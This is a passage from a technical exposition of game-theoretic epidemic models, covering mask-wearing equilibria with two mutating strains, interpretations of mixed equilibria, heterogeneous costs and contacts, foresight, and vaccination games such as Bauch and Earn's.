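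Maitra and colleagues rule this out for their model of two strains. The stronger strain, H, has both a higher transmission rate and a higher reproduction number than the weaker one, L. A person carries one strain at a time. A virus inside an infected person can mutate from the stronger strain to the weaker at a rate qHL, and from the weaker to the stronger at a rate qLH. Protection leaves the same fraction α of the risk from both. The gain from protecting adds up the two risks, each with its own loss:

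G(z) = (1 − α)(ρHβH IH*(z) + ρLβL IL*(z)).

Their theorem has the same form as the result for one strain. The thresholds are G(1) and G(0), and there is exactly one equilibrium share at any cost between them. The theorem assumes that mutation and recovery are slow compared with transmission. Specifically, the total rates at which infected people recover or change strain, γH + qHL and γL + qLH, must both be at most the smaller of αβH and αβL.

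The proof rests on a lemma that infection with each strain falls as the protected share rises. The reason is that a mask slows both strains by the same factor. Protection enters the equations only through w(z)S, where S is the susceptible fraction of the population. At an endemic level, infections with the stronger strain are constant, and so are infections with the weaker one. Each of these facts gives a formula for the ratio of weaker to stronger infections:

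IL/IH = (γH + qHL − βHw(z)S)/qLH

IL/IH = qHL/(γL + qLH − βLw(z)S).

As w(z)S grows, the upper formula gives a smaller ratio between the strains and the lower one a larger ratio, so the two can agree at only one value of w(z)S. Since z appears nowhere else, that value and the ratio are the same for every protected share. When more people wear masks, w(z) falls and the susceptible fraction rises just enough to keep w(z)S constant. Total infection drops, and both strains drop in the same proportion.

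Let v be the fixed value. The total infected fraction is then 1 − v/w(z), which is the one-strain formula with v in place of γ/β. So the two-strain game is the original game with an R0 of 1/v and a loss rate ρβ averaged over the strains in their fixed proportions. This assumes that masks work equally well against both strains. Maitra and colleagues mention unequal protection as future work.

### Is the assumption about mutation needed?

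Maitra and colleagues use their assumption to prove that each protected share has only one endemic level. They draw a closed curve around the possible combinations of infection with the two strains and count how many times the direction of change turns along the curve. The assumption fixes the direction at one corner and near the disease-free point.

The two formulas for the ratio give a shorter proof that works without it, as long as both mutation rates are positive. When w(z)S is close to zero, the upper formula gives the larger ratio, because (γH + qHL)(γL + qLH) is greater than qHLqLH. As w(z)S grows, either the upper ratio drops to zero or the lower one grows without limit, so they must meet. They meet only once, which gives exactly one value of v.

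An endemic level exists if S = v/w(z) is less than 1. When everyone protects, this requires v < α, meaning that the infection can persist despite universal protection. That level is also stable, since the paper's proofs of local stability and of the absence of endless cycles do not use the assumption. The theorem therefore needs only that R0 stays above 1 when everyone protects.

The difference matters when one strain spreads poorly. Suppose the transmission rates are 0.65 for the stronger strain and 0.25 for the weaker one, the recovery rates are 0.1 and 0.2, both mutation rates are 0.05, and protection leaves 65% of the risk. The assumption fails because it requires 0.25 to be no larger than 0.16, but v is about 0.21, far below 0.65. When everyone protects, about 67% of the population is infected, four fifths of them with the stronger strain. On its own, the weaker strain would die out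 under universal protection, but mutation keeps supplying it.

*Within-host phenotypic evolution and the population-level control of chronic viral infections* has a similar result for any number of strains. In its baseline model, a unique endemic equilibrium exists whenever R0 is above 1. The proportions of the strains come from the dominant eigenvector of the matrix that describes them. This mix reproduces itself from one round of infection to the next.

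### What the thresholds look like with two strains

Maitra and colleagues simulate two strains with reproduction numbers of 6.5 and 2.5, guided by early and later estimates for the coronavirus. The stronger strain has a transmission rate of 0.65, a recovery rate of 0.1 and a cost of 100 per infection. The weaker strain has a transmission rate of 0.5, a recovery rate of 0.2 and a cost of 70 per infection. Protection still leaves 65% of the risk.

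The table gives the two threshold costs for the mutation rates simulated in the paper. These costs come from solving the model's equations directly. The paper's printed formula for the stronger strain under one-way mutation gives a negative infected fraction, about −0.2 at a mutation rate of 0.01 when nobody protects.

| Mutation rate, stronger to weaker | Mutation rate, weaker to stronger | Infected with stronger strain if nobody protects | Infected with weaker strain if nobody protects | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
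|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 76% | 7% | 16.21 | 18.20 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 10% | 55% | 6.30 | 8.94 |
| 0.19 | 0 | 0% | 60% | 4.71 | 7.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 65% | 16% | 14.54 | 16.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 27% | 12.47 | 14.79 |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 35% | 38% | 10.24 | 12.72 |

Both cost thresholds fall as the stronger strain mutates into the weaker one more often. The weaker strain spreads more slowly and does less harm, so protection benefits people less, even when nearly as many people are infected. At a cost of 10, everyone protects if the one-way mutation rate is 0.01 and nobody does if it is 0.13. Most of the population is infected in both cases, but with different strains.

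At a one-way mutation rate of 0.01, v is about 0.17, and the loss rate averaged over the two strains is about 62.6. A protection cost of 17 is between the thresholds. People are indifferent when the infected fraction is 17/(0.35 × 62.6), or about 78%. The susceptible fraction is then 22%, so w must be about 0.75, which means 70% of susceptible people protect.

With one-way mutation from the stronger strain, the same protected share can have two endemic levels, one with both strains and one with only the weaker. Only the level that leaves fewer people susceptible is stable, so the gain still has a single value. The stronger strain persists only if w(z)S is at least (0.1 + qHL)/0.65, while the weaker strain alone requires 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. These thresholds are equal at a mutation rate qHL of 0.16. Both strains persist below that rate, and the stronger one disappears above it. Protection multiplies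 both transmission rates by the same factor, so it does not affect this comparison. Good enough protection can end the whole epidemic, but it cannot remove one strain and leave the other.

If mutation goes only from the weaker strain to the stronger, the weaker one always dies out. The game then has one strain, and its thresholds are about 17.4 and 19.3 at any mutation rate.

At a mutation rate of 0.13, the strain with the higher reproduction number infects far fewer people than the other. Meehan, Cocks and colleagues (2016), in *Coupled, multi-strain epidemic models of mutating pathogens*, found that this can happen in a broad class of models with one-way mutation, including models with temporary or lasting immunity. They studied drug resistance, where a strain can become resistant when treatment fails. A strain may therefore be common because a rarer strain that spreads better keeps mutating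 into it.

In the simulations, Maitra and colleagues raised the cost of protection from 1 to 31 and let people revise their choices over time. Everyone protected at low costs. As the cost rose, the protected share fell to zero and infection with each surviving strain increased, as the lemma implies. These simulations use the same payoffs and disease equations as the theorem, so they check the mathematics but do not test how people behave.

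## If everyone is indifferent, what fixes the share who protect?

When the cost of protection is between the two thresholds, the model gives an exact protected share, even though each susceptible person is indifferent between protecting and not protecting. In the mask example, two thirds of susceptible people wear a mask that costs 1.50 a day, and each of them would do just as well without it. A person's own payoff doesn't explain why the share is two thirds rather than one half.

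### Just above and just below the share

People are indifferent only while the share who wear masks stays at two thirds. If it drops to 60%, the infected fraction settles at about 52% instead of 50%, and a mask saves its wearer 1.57 a day, more than it costs. If the share rises to 70%, the infected fraction falls to about 49%, and a mask saves 1.46 a day, less than it costs. Either change in the infected fraction gives people a reason to move the share back to two thirds.

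Biologists turned this idea into a formal test. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy for animal conflicts, and Reinhard Selten explained it at the 1994 Nobel seminar, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). At a mixed equilibrium, other strategies do just as well as the equilibrium one, so they could spread by chance. The test rules this out if the equilibrium strategy does better against a population of such rivals than the rivals do themselves.

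The mask game passes this test. If everyone wore a mask every day, a mask would save its wearer 1.00 a day, so each person would lose 0.50 a day by wearing one. Someone who wore it two days out of three would lose only 0.33 a day on average. If nobody wore one, a mask would save its wearer 2.00 a day, and someone who wore it two days out of three would gain an average of 0.33 a day over everyone else.

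The incentive that returns the share to two thirds is weak when the share is already close. At 66%, a mask saves less than one cent a day after its cost. If people ignore differences of up to five cents a day, any share from about 62% to 71% could persist. The model's exact share is the centre of a range whose width depends on how small a difference people notice.

### Does everyone roll a die?

In the textbook account of a mixed equilibrium, people randomise, so each susceptible person would wear a mask each day with probability two thirds.

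In a large population, this independent randomising produces nearly the same share of mask wearers every day. If 500,000 people are susceptible, the number of wearers is within about 700 of 333,333 on roughly 95% of days, which keeps the share within little more than a tenth of a percentage point of two-thirds. Once everyone has chosen, masks still save almost exactly what they cost, so hardly anyone has a reason to regret their choice. *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2015) gives a precise account of such randomising in games with so many players that no single one matters.

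There are two objections to the idea that each person decides whether to protect by rolling a die. People do not seem to choose masks this way, and an indifferent person has no reason to protect with probability two thirds rather than one half or zero, because that probability matters only for keeping other people indifferent.

### Fixed habits

Nash gave an explanation that does not require anyone to choose at random. It appeared only in his 1950 doctoral thesis, so few game theorists knew of it until the 1990s. In this "mass action" interpretation, many people play the game repeatedly and learn from experience how well each option does. They need not know the game's full structure or reason about it in any complex way. Nash argued that they will use only options that do best against the average behaviour of the others. The shares who choose each option then form an equilibrium, even if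 each person always sticks to one option.

Nash imagined a separate population for each position in the game, with players drawn from each at random. The mask game has only one population, a situation that biologists call "playing the field", but the idea carries over. Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, writes g(x, y) for the payoff to someone who uses strategy x when the population strategy is y, and defines an equilibrium as a y for which

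g(y, y) ≥ g(x, y) for every x.

This condition can describe a population in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy y. If payoffs are linear in a person's own strategy x, it can also describe a population in which people use different strategies and almost everyone's is a best response. Mask payoffs are linear because a person who wears a mask half the time gets the average of the two payoffs. Two thirds can therefore be the probability that each person wears a mask or the proportion of people who always wear one.

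The two descriptions differ in what happens to individuals. If everyone randomises afresh each day, everyone is infected half of the time in the long run. If instead some people always wear a mask when susceptible and others never do, half of the population must still be infected for masks to be just worth wearing. Wearers then spend 3/7 of their time infected and the others 3/5, so wearers must make up 7/12 of the population, or about 58%, to bring the average to one half. Because wearers are infected less often, they make up two thirds of the susceptible people at any moment.

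In both populations, half the people are infected and two thirds of the susceptible wear masks, so a survey on a single day could not distinguish the two. Following the same people for months would show lasting differences in illness between wearers and others if people have fixed habits, and none if they randomise.

Fixed habits describe a large population better than individual randomization does, because no one has to choose a probability. They do not explain how the right number of people came to have each habit. Nash assumed stable frequencies and showed that they must be an equilibrium, but he did not show that a population would reach them.

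### The probability as a belief

A third account treats the probability as other people's belief. In Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), each player chooses a definite action, and the mixture represents what others think the player will do. Your neighbour has already decided whether to wear a mask, and the two thirds is your estimate because you don't know the decision.

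Aumann and Brandenburger identified conditions that are sufficient for such beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the game, knows the other's beliefs and knows that the other is rational. With three or more players, the result also assumes a common prior, meaning that the players' estimates differ only because they have different information. Their beliefs must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger stress that these conditions are not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

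The mask game doesn't require common knowledge of one another's beliefs, which is hard to imagine among a million people. Aumann and Brandenburger also note that if each player is rational and knows what the others are doing, their choices form an equilibrium, and no one needs to know what anyone else knows. A person in the mask game needs to know even less, only the infected fraction, because nothing else about the others affects the payoff.

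Beliefs also cannot drift far from behaviour in a large population. If everyone believes that two thirds of susceptible people wear masks when only half do, infection settles at about 56% instead of the 50% that belief implies, and anyone who follows the infection figures can see that the belief is wrong. A game played once between two people produces no such figure, and one choice can't show that a belief of two thirds was mistaken.

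Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, holds that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, "two thirds" is part of a person's reasons for wearing a mask, which is a sensible plan because others are likely to behave in a way that makes it worthwhile. Rubinstein also sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use in social reasoning, not an attempt to predict behaviour. Epidemic modellers want a prediction, so they need two thirds to be the actual share of people who wear masks.

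### Small groups

In a small group, one person's choice changes the risk to the others, and these accounts give different answers. Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, describe a group of three people, one of them infected. If either of the other two gets vaccinated, both are safe. Each would vaccinate if sure the other won't, and would decline if sure the other will.

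Suppose two people each decide whether to get a vaccine that costs 5. An unvaccinated person loses 20 on average if the other is also unvaccinated, and nothing otherwise. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one person gets vaccinated and the other doesn't. In the third, each gets vaccinated with probability 75%, because an unvaccinated person's expected loss is then 25% of 20, or 5, which equals the cost of the vaccine.

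Randomising works badly with only two people. In 56% of cases both vaccinate, and each would have done better to skip the vaccine and save its cost of 5. In another 6% neither does, and each would have done better to vaccinate. These regrets vanish in a city because the random choices average out.

Being unpredictable gives neither person an advantage in the mixed equilibrium, although Lim and Zhang say that people randomise to gain a strategic advantage. Each person loses 5 on average, the same as if they had vaccinated for certain. In the other equilibria, one person loses 5 and the other loses nothing.

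Their main game has eight players, who decide at the same time. If v of the others are vaccinated, an unvaccinated player becomes infected with probability 1 − 8/[R0(8 − v)], or zero if that is negative. In one version R0 is 4, the vaccine costs 5 and an infection costs 80. With five others vaccinated, the risk is one third and the vaccine is worth buying. With six, the risk is zero. Lim and Zhang find three classes of equilibrium:

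- In the pure equilibria, exactly six players vaccinate. Any six will do, so there are 28 of these.
- In the partially mixed equilibria, some players make a definite choice and others randomise. For example, five vaccinate for certain and the other three each do so with a probability of about 57%.
- In the totally mixed equilibrium, all eight vaccinate with the same probability, about 89%.

The number of vaccinated people is six in the first class of equilibria, about 6.7 on average in the example of the second, and 7.1 in the third. The group always reaches herd immunity in the pure equilibria and about 95% of the time in the totally mixed one. In a large population, all three would give nearly the same share, because one person more or less would hardly change the risk.

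Lim and Zhang set aside the equilibria in which identical players behave differently, because the players would need to coordinate precisely on who does what. Eight strangers deciding at once cannot coordinate this way, and in the laboratory the choices did not match the pure equilibria. A family or a village might be able to, since its members can talk or take turns.

According to the paper, all four versions of the game have equilibria with just enough vaccinated players for herd immunity. This is wrong for the version in which R0 is 2 and an infection costs 8. The risk of infection in that version is never above 50%, so an unvaccinated player loses at most 4 on average, which is less than the vaccine costs. In the only equilibrium, nobody vaccinates.

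### When fixed habits fail in a finite population

Nash's account can fail when the population is finite. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011) show in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* that some mixed equilibria then have no counterpart in which each person makes a definite choice.

Suppose ten people meet at random in pairs, and each earns 1 if their choices match. An even split is an equilibrium in theory, but it is unstable. If five people choose A and five choose B, a person who chooses A faces four others who chose A and five who chose B, and so does better to switch. Now suppose that people earn 1 if their choices differ. A person who chooses A earns 1 five times out of nine, and would earn it only four times out of nine after switching, so the even split holds.

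Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that in games with two players and two options, a mixed equilibrium has such a counterpart exactly when it is neutrally stable. Neutral stability is slightly weaker than evolutionary stability because it allows a small group that behaves differently to do as well as everyone else, but not better. The mixed equilibrium is neutrally stable in games where an option becomes less attractive as more people choose it, such as the mask game. In the earlier example of 100 computers, every owner strictly prefers their own choice.

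*Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability in large- and finite-population "playing the field" models* shows that when payoffs depend on the whole population and vary smoothly enough, evolutionary stability in a large population corresponds to a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The correspondence holds approximately in finite populations.

### Slightly different costs

People differ in how much they mind a mask, and even small differences remove nearly all of the indifference. Harsanyi (1973) used this idea in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* to justify mixed equilibria in general. At the 1994 seminar he recalled being bothered that a player at a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other strategies that do equally well, which makes the equilibrium potentially unstable. He showed that almost all Nash equilibria can be seen as equilibria of a version of the game in which payoffs fluctuate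 slightly at random and each player has a single best choice. Game theorists call this purification.

In the mask game it takes three steps. Let F(c) be the fraction of susceptible people for whom a mask costs less than c.

1. A person wears a mask if it costs them less than the gain from protecting, G(z).
2. The fraction of people for whom this is true is F(G(z)).
3. In equilibrium, this fraction must be the share that produced the gain in the first place, so z = F(G(z)).

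When z rises, G(z) falls, and F(G(z)) falls or stays the same. The two sides can therefore be equal at only one share.

Return to costs per ten days, measured in multiples of the loss from one infection, so that 0.75 is 1.50 a day. Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.80 instead of being 0.75 for everyone. Then F(c) = 10c − 7 within that range, and the equation becomes

z = 10G(z) − 7, which simplifies to z² − 10z + 6 = 0.

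The solution between 0 and 1 is 5 − √19, or about 64%. People whose cost is below about 0.764 wear a mask, and the rest don't. Only a negligible part of the population has a cost exactly at that cutoff and is indifferent. Everyone else prefers the choice they make, though an observer who can't see their costs might think they were choosing at random.

The share is 64% rather than 67% because, if two thirds of people wore masks, the highest cost among wearers would be about 0.767, but the gain from wearing one would be only 0.75. When fewer than half of people protect, the same spread in costs raises the share. If costs run evenly from 0.85 to 0.95 instead of being 0.90 for everyone, the share is 37% instead of 33%.

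As the spread of costs narrows, the share who protect approaches the two thirds of the original game. With costs from 0.74 to 0.76, the share is 66.1%. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter in the limit, because if some people protect and others don't, the gain from protecting must lie between the lowest and highest cost. When both are close to 0.75, the share must be close to two thirds.

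In Harsanyi's games, it matters that players cannot see each other's payoffs, because otherwise their choices would be predictable. In a large population, this secrecy is unnecessary, since only the distribution of costs affects the outcome. It still matters that costs vary independently between people. If a heatwave made masks more unpleasant for everybody at once, people would again be indifferent, but with a different share protecting. That share is 75% at a common cost of 0.70 and 57% at 0.80.

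In the equation, F is the distribution of costs among susceptible people. If each person's cost is a lasting trait, distributed uniformly across the whole population, people with low costs wear masks, fall ill less often and so make up a larger share of the susceptible than of the population. About 65% of susceptible people are then protected.

Some models include large differences between people. Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information*, study a one-time, fully effective vaccine whose cost varies from person to person, from zero to a maximum. An unvaccinated person's risk of infection is proportional to the unvaccinated share. If that risk would be 50% with nobody vaccinated, and the highest vaccine cost equals the loss from infection, the third of people with the lowest costs vaccinate. For the person at the boundary, the vaccine's cost and the expected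 loss from staying unvaccinated are both one third of the loss from infection.

If people also differ in how much an infection would harm them, no single cost separates those who vaccinate from those who don't. Someone who would become very ill may vaccinate even at a high cost. In the same example, with losses spread evenly from zero to the old value and independent of vaccine costs, a person vaccinates if the vaccine costs less than 0.4 times their loss from infection, and only 20% do. Indifferent people again make up a negligible share, because they lie along a line in the square of possible costs and losses, and a line has no area.

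### Different numbers of contacts

People also differ in how many others they meet. In the model of *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, a person with d contacts faces d times the infection pressure Θ, the probability that a randomly chosen contact passes on the infection. Write c for the cost of protection and L for the loss from infection, with α the residual risk as before. People with d contacts then protect once Θ is above

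c/[L(1 − α)d].

The threshold falls as the number of contacts rises, so people with the most contacts protect first. Someone with four contacts protects at a quarter of the infection pressure at which someone with one contact does.

The paper's numerical example has equal numbers of people with one, two, three and four contacts. Protection halves the risk and an infection costs 20, so the thresholds are c/10, c/20, c/30 and c/40. When protection costs c = 10, everyone with three or four contacts protects, nobody else does, and the pressure settles at about 0.423. At that pressure, protection saves people with one, two, three and four contacts about 4.2, 8.5, 12.7 and 16.9. None of these savings equals the cost of 10, so nobody is indifferent, even though only some people protect.

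At a cost of 8, no such clean division works. If nobody with two contacts protected, the pressure would be 0.423, above their threshold of 0.4, and they would all want protection. If they all protected, the pressure would be 0.396, just below the threshold, and they would all want to stop. The pressure is exactly 0.4, leaving them indifferent, when about 91% of the susceptible people with two contacts protect. At that pressure, everyone with more contacts strictly prefers protection, and everyone with one contact strictly prefers to go without.

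In the simulations, the population took longer to settle at a cost of 8 than at a cost of 10, as expected when the people who have to adjust gain little by doing so. The comment after the theorem in the paper implies that people with three contacts split between protecting and not protecting at this cost, but the proof and the simulation both show that people with two contacts do.

The uniqueness proof compares the pressure with each group's threshold as protection is withdrawn from one group after another, starting with the people who have the fewest contacts. The pressure rises at each step, from about 0.381 when everyone protects to 0.396, 0.423, 0.454 and finally 0.486 when nobody does. The threshold of the next group falls at each step because that group has more contacts, so the pressure and the threshold can cross only once. If a group's threshold lies between the pressure with that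 group protected and the pressure without it, some of its members protect and others don't. If no group's threshold does, each group either protects entirely or not at all.

Solving the model's equations for each cost gives the full sequence.

| Cost of protection | People with all susceptible members of their group protected | Group that divides |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.81 | One or more contacts | None |
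| 3.81 to 3.96 | Two or more contacts | One contact |
| 3.96 to 7.92 | Two or more contacts | None |
| 7.92 to 8.46 | Three or more contacts | Two contacts |
| 8.46 to 12.69 | Three or more contacts | None |
| 12.69 to 13.63 | Four contacts | Three contacts |
| 13.63 to 18.17 | Four contacts | None |
| 18.17 to 19.44 | No one | Four contacts |
| Above 19.44 | No one | None |

Like the original game, this one has two threshold costs, 3.81 and 19.44. At costs between them, some people protect and others don't, as before, but a group is indifferent in less than a fifth of that range.

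## How do the thresholds change with foresight or a one-time vaccine?

The threshold costs so far apply to people who compare today's cost with today's risk. For them, a mask in the running example is worth up to 2.00 a day. It is worth at most a third of that to someone who thinks ahead, because a person who avoids infection today will probably be infected soon anyway.

A vaccine has a one-time cost but can protect someone for years, so whether it is worth having depends on their chance of catching the disease over a lifetime, or before the epidemic ends.

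### Infections that are only postponed

Write h = βI for the rate at which an unprotected susceptible person catches the infection. Someone who never wears a mask stays healthy for 1/h days on average, is ill for 1/γ days, and then starts again. Each cycle contains one infection, so the average loss per day is

ρ/(1/h + 1/γ) = ρhγ/(h + γ).

Someone who always wears a mask when susceptible catches the infection at the lower rate αh and is susceptible for a share γ/(γ + αh) of the time. On those days the mask and the remaining risk cost C + αρh, so the average loss per day is

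(C + αρh)γ/(γ + αh).

Wearing a mask is the better habit if the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

C < (1 − α)ρh × γ/(h + γ).

The part before the multiplication sign is the myopic gain from protecting. The fraction after it is the share of time an unprotected person spends susceptible. This share is always below 1, so foresight lowers the gain.

If nobody wears a mask, h is 0.2 per day and the fraction is one third, so the upper threshold falls from 2.00 a day to 0.67. If everybody wears one, h is 0.1 and the fraction is one half, so the lower threshold falls from 1.00 to 0.50. Added up over ten days, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 times the loss from one infection, and the upper threshold falls from 1 to 1/3 times that loss.

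The reason is that someone who is already ill can't catch the infection again. When nobody wears a mask, each person loses 1.33 a day in the long run, or 13.33 over the ten days that an infection lasts. Catching the infection causes a loss of 20 but spares the person those 13.33, so the net loss is only 6.67. A mask that removes half of a 0.2 daily risk therefore saves 0.1 × 6.67, or 0.67 a day.

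If people care about the future but discount later losses at a rate δ, the fraction becomes (γ + δ)/(h + γ + δ). A very large δ gives the myopic rule, and δ = 0 gives the long-run comparison. The table shows the thresholds in the mask example.

| How people weigh later losses | Everyone protects below | No one protects above |
|---|---|---|
| Only the present counts | 1.00 a day | 2.00 a day |
| A loss ten days away counts for 37% of a loss today | 0.67 a day | 1.00 a day |
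| All days count equally | 0.50 a day | 0.67 a day |

An infection lasts only days, so an ordinary financial discount rate, such as 5% a year, gives the same thresholds to the cent as no discounting. *SIS Epidemic Propagation Under Strategic Non-Myopic Protection* (Maitra, Hota and Srivastava, 2023) studies the SIS game with forward-looking players. *Learning to Mitigate Epidemic Risks* (2023) uses a larger model in which people maximise long-run discounted rewards. They choose among vaccination, testing and social activity, and may be infected or immune without knowing it.

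With foresight, the gain from protection still shrinks as more people protect, because h falls and h/(h + γ) falls with it. At most one intermediate share can therefore be an equilibrium. If people have foresight and a mask costs 0.60 a day, two thirds of susceptible people wear one and half the population is infected. Myopic people reach the same state when a mask costs 1.50 a day.

When wearing a mask costs 1.50 a day, people who always wear one in the myopic equilibrium lose 1.71 a day on average, and people who never do lose 1.20. Both choices give the same payoff on any day when a person is susceptible, but wearers are susceptible more often, so they bear the costs of being susceptible on more days. If people judged each habit by its results over several years, they would stop wearing masks at that cost.

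The gap between the myopic and foresighted rules grows with R0. With foresight, the upper threshold is (1 − α)ργ(1 − 1/R0), which never exceeds (1 − α)ργ, or 1.00 a day in the example. The myopic threshold has no such limit. At an R0 of 15 it is 14.00 a day, although a person who was ill all the time would lose only 2.00 a day.

Foresight barely changes the threshold for a rare infection. Someone who catches a ten-day cold about once a year is susceptible 97% of the time, so foresight lowers the gain from a mask by only 3%. If a year of immunity followed each cold, and the risk while susceptible stayed the same, the person would be susceptible only about half the time, and foresight would roughly halve the gain. In general, the gain with foresight is (1 − α)ρh/(1 + hT), where T is the average time a person spends ill or immune after each infection.

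These calculations follow a general method from Reluga and Galvani (2011), which Olson and Reluga use in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*. A person moves between health states at rates that depend on their own strategy and on how common infection is. Each state and each move has a cost, and adding these up gives the person's expected loss for any strategy, whatever the rest of the population does. A strategy is an equilibrium if it minimises this loss when everyone else uses it too. The method works for masks, vaccines and distancing schedules, which differ in the states a person can reach.

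### A vaccine at birth

In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) consider childhood diseases such as measles and whooping cough, where parents decide once whether to vaccinate and infection leaves lasting immunity. Suppose the vaccine works completely. Let r be its cost, including any risk of side effects, as a fraction of the loss from the disease, and let p be the share of newborns who are vaccinated. Parents need to know the chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease.

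It follows from three steps, where μ is both the birth rate and the death rate, and f is the rate at which an unvaccinated susceptible person catches the disease.

1. In the long run each case leads to exactly one new case, so the susceptible fraction of the population is 1/R0.
2. New susceptible people are born at the rate μ(1 − p), and susceptible people leave through infection or death at the rate (f + μ)/R0. Setting the two equal gives f = μ[R0(1 − p) − 1].
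3. An unvaccinated child catches the disease before dying of something else with probability f/(f + μ), which is 1 − 1/[R0(1 − p)].

Parents are indifferent when this probability equals r. Solving for p gives the equilibrium coverage

p = 1 − 1/[R0(1 − r)],

as long as r is below 1 − 1/R0. At or above that value nobody vaccinates, because even in an unvaccinated population the lifetime chance of catching the disease is no greater than r. The lower threshold is zero, as for any perfect protection.

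Vaccine coverage does not depend on the birth rate. A disease that infects people at an average age of four gives the same coverage as one that infects them at twenty if R0 and r are the same, because only the lifetime chance of infection matters. The cut-off 1 − 1/R0 also matches the upper threshold for a perfect mask under foresight, when the cost of wearing the mask for the length of one infection is divided by the loss from that infection. The value 1 − 1/R0 is the share of time an unprotected person spends ill in the mask game, and the chance that an unprotected person ever falls ill in the vaccine game.

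| Cost of the vaccine relative to the disease, r | Coverage if R0 = 5 | Coverage if R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | just under 80% | just under 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 86.7% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

Coverage barely responds to the vaccine's cost while that cost is low, because a small drop in coverage is enough to raise the lifetime risk of infection by 0.1. When r rises from almost nothing to 0.1, coverage falls by about two percentage points for the less contagious disease and by less than one for the more contagious one. Close to the cut-off, the same change in r reduces coverage far more.

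According to Bauch and Earn, a rise in the perceived risk of a vaccine tends to reduce uptake more for diseases that spread more easily. The formula gives this result in a severe scare. If perceived r rises from 0.1 to 0.95, coverage falls from 92.6% to zero for the disease with an R0 of 15, and from 77.8% to zero for the disease with an R0 of 5. In a moderate scare, where perceived r rises only to 0.5, coverage falls more for the less contagious disease, by 18 percentage points compared with 6.

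Bauch and Earn also conclude that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if people's fear of the vaccine falls a lot. The equilibrium returns to its old value once r does, but the incentive to vaccinate is weak during the recovery. Suppose R0 is 5 and perceived r jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when coverage is 77.8%. Parents then believe that refusing saves them 0.8 of the loss from the disease. Once r is back at 0.1 and coverage has recovered to 75%, an unvaccinated child's risk of infection is 20%, so vaccinating saves only 0.1 of that loss. This saving shrinks to zero as coverage approaches 77.8%.

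The formula treats each family as too small to affect the spread of disease. Balabanova and Duong (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, relax this by letting a share ε of the population change its vaccination probability together. Members of such a group notice that their own vaccinations lower the risk to those in the group who stay unvaccinated. The condition for equilibrium gains an extra term:

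π(p) − r − επ′(p)(1 − p) = 0,

where π(p) is the chance that an unvaccinated person is eventually infected and π′ is its slope. The slope is negative, so the extra term favours vaccination. With ε = 0 the condition is the old one, π(p) = r.

Putting Bauch and Earn's risk into this condition gives p = 1 − (1 − ε)/[R0(1 − r)]. With R0 = 5 and r = 0.1, coverage rises from 77.8% to 78.9% if groups of 5% of the population decide together, and to 80%, enough to eliminate the disease, if groups of 10% do. Larger groups would not raise coverage further, because the disease would already be eliminated. Fairly small groups can therefore achieve elimination when r is low, but at r = 0.5 each group would have to contain half the population.

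Balabanova and Duong prove that there is a single equilibrium if the risk curve π flattens as coverage rises. Their theorem does not cover the Bauch–Earn curve, which steepens, but the direct solution above still gives only one equilibrium share. There can be more than one equilibrium with other curves and a positive ε, or with an imperfect vaccine.

### Vaccines that wear off, and vaccines that can wait

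The cut-off is much lower for a vaccine whose protection fades. In the Ebola game of Brettin and colleagues, a dose protects for about a year of a 60-year life, and the cut-off is below 1/61 because a dose may only postpone an infection.

Suppose an unvaccinated person faces a constant risk and can catch the disease once. A dose suspends the risk for a year on average, after which it returns in full unless the person has died of something else. The chance of dying during that protection is 1 in 61, so one dose removes only 1/61 of the person's lifetime risk. Even if the person were otherwise certain to catch Ebola eventually, one dose could not be worth more than 1/61 of the loss. Lifelong protection takes 61 doses on average and is worthwhile only if their total cost is below the loss from one case.

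In the smallpox game of Bauch and colleagues, people can also wait and seek the vaccine only after an attack. Write dv for the probability of dying from the vaccine, ds for that of dying from smallpox, a for the probability of an attack, and φ(p) for the chance that a person who delays is infected after an attack, given that a share p vaccinated in advance. Vaccination in the model continues after an attack until no susceptible person is left, so anyone who delays and escapes infection gets the vaccine then. The two risks of death are

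vaccinate now: dv

delay: a[φ(p)ds + (1 − φ(p))dv].

Nobody vaccinates in advance if, at p = 0, the second risk is no greater than the first. Otherwise there is exactly one equilibrium share, because φ falls strictly as p rises.

Smallpox kills 30% of the people it infects in this model. At the 19% equilibrium, with a 1% chance of attack, φ(p) is therefore about 0.00033, so an attack would infect about one in 3,000 of those who delay. If people put the chance of an attack at 4.7%, they are indifferent between vaccinating and delaying when that risk is about one in 15,000.

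Delaying vaccination is attractive because the attack probably won't come, and if it does, most people who waited can still be vaccinated in time. In the model, health authorities start mass vaccination 14 days after the attack, and the disease incubates for 11 days on average, so it has little time to spread widely. The equilibrium share is sensitive to all of these assumptions. When Bauch and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of parameters at random from plausible ranges, the average share was 48%, compared with 19% from their best estimates, and the results varied widely. If R0 or the chance of attack is low enough, nobody vaccinates in advance.

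### Epidemics with a known end

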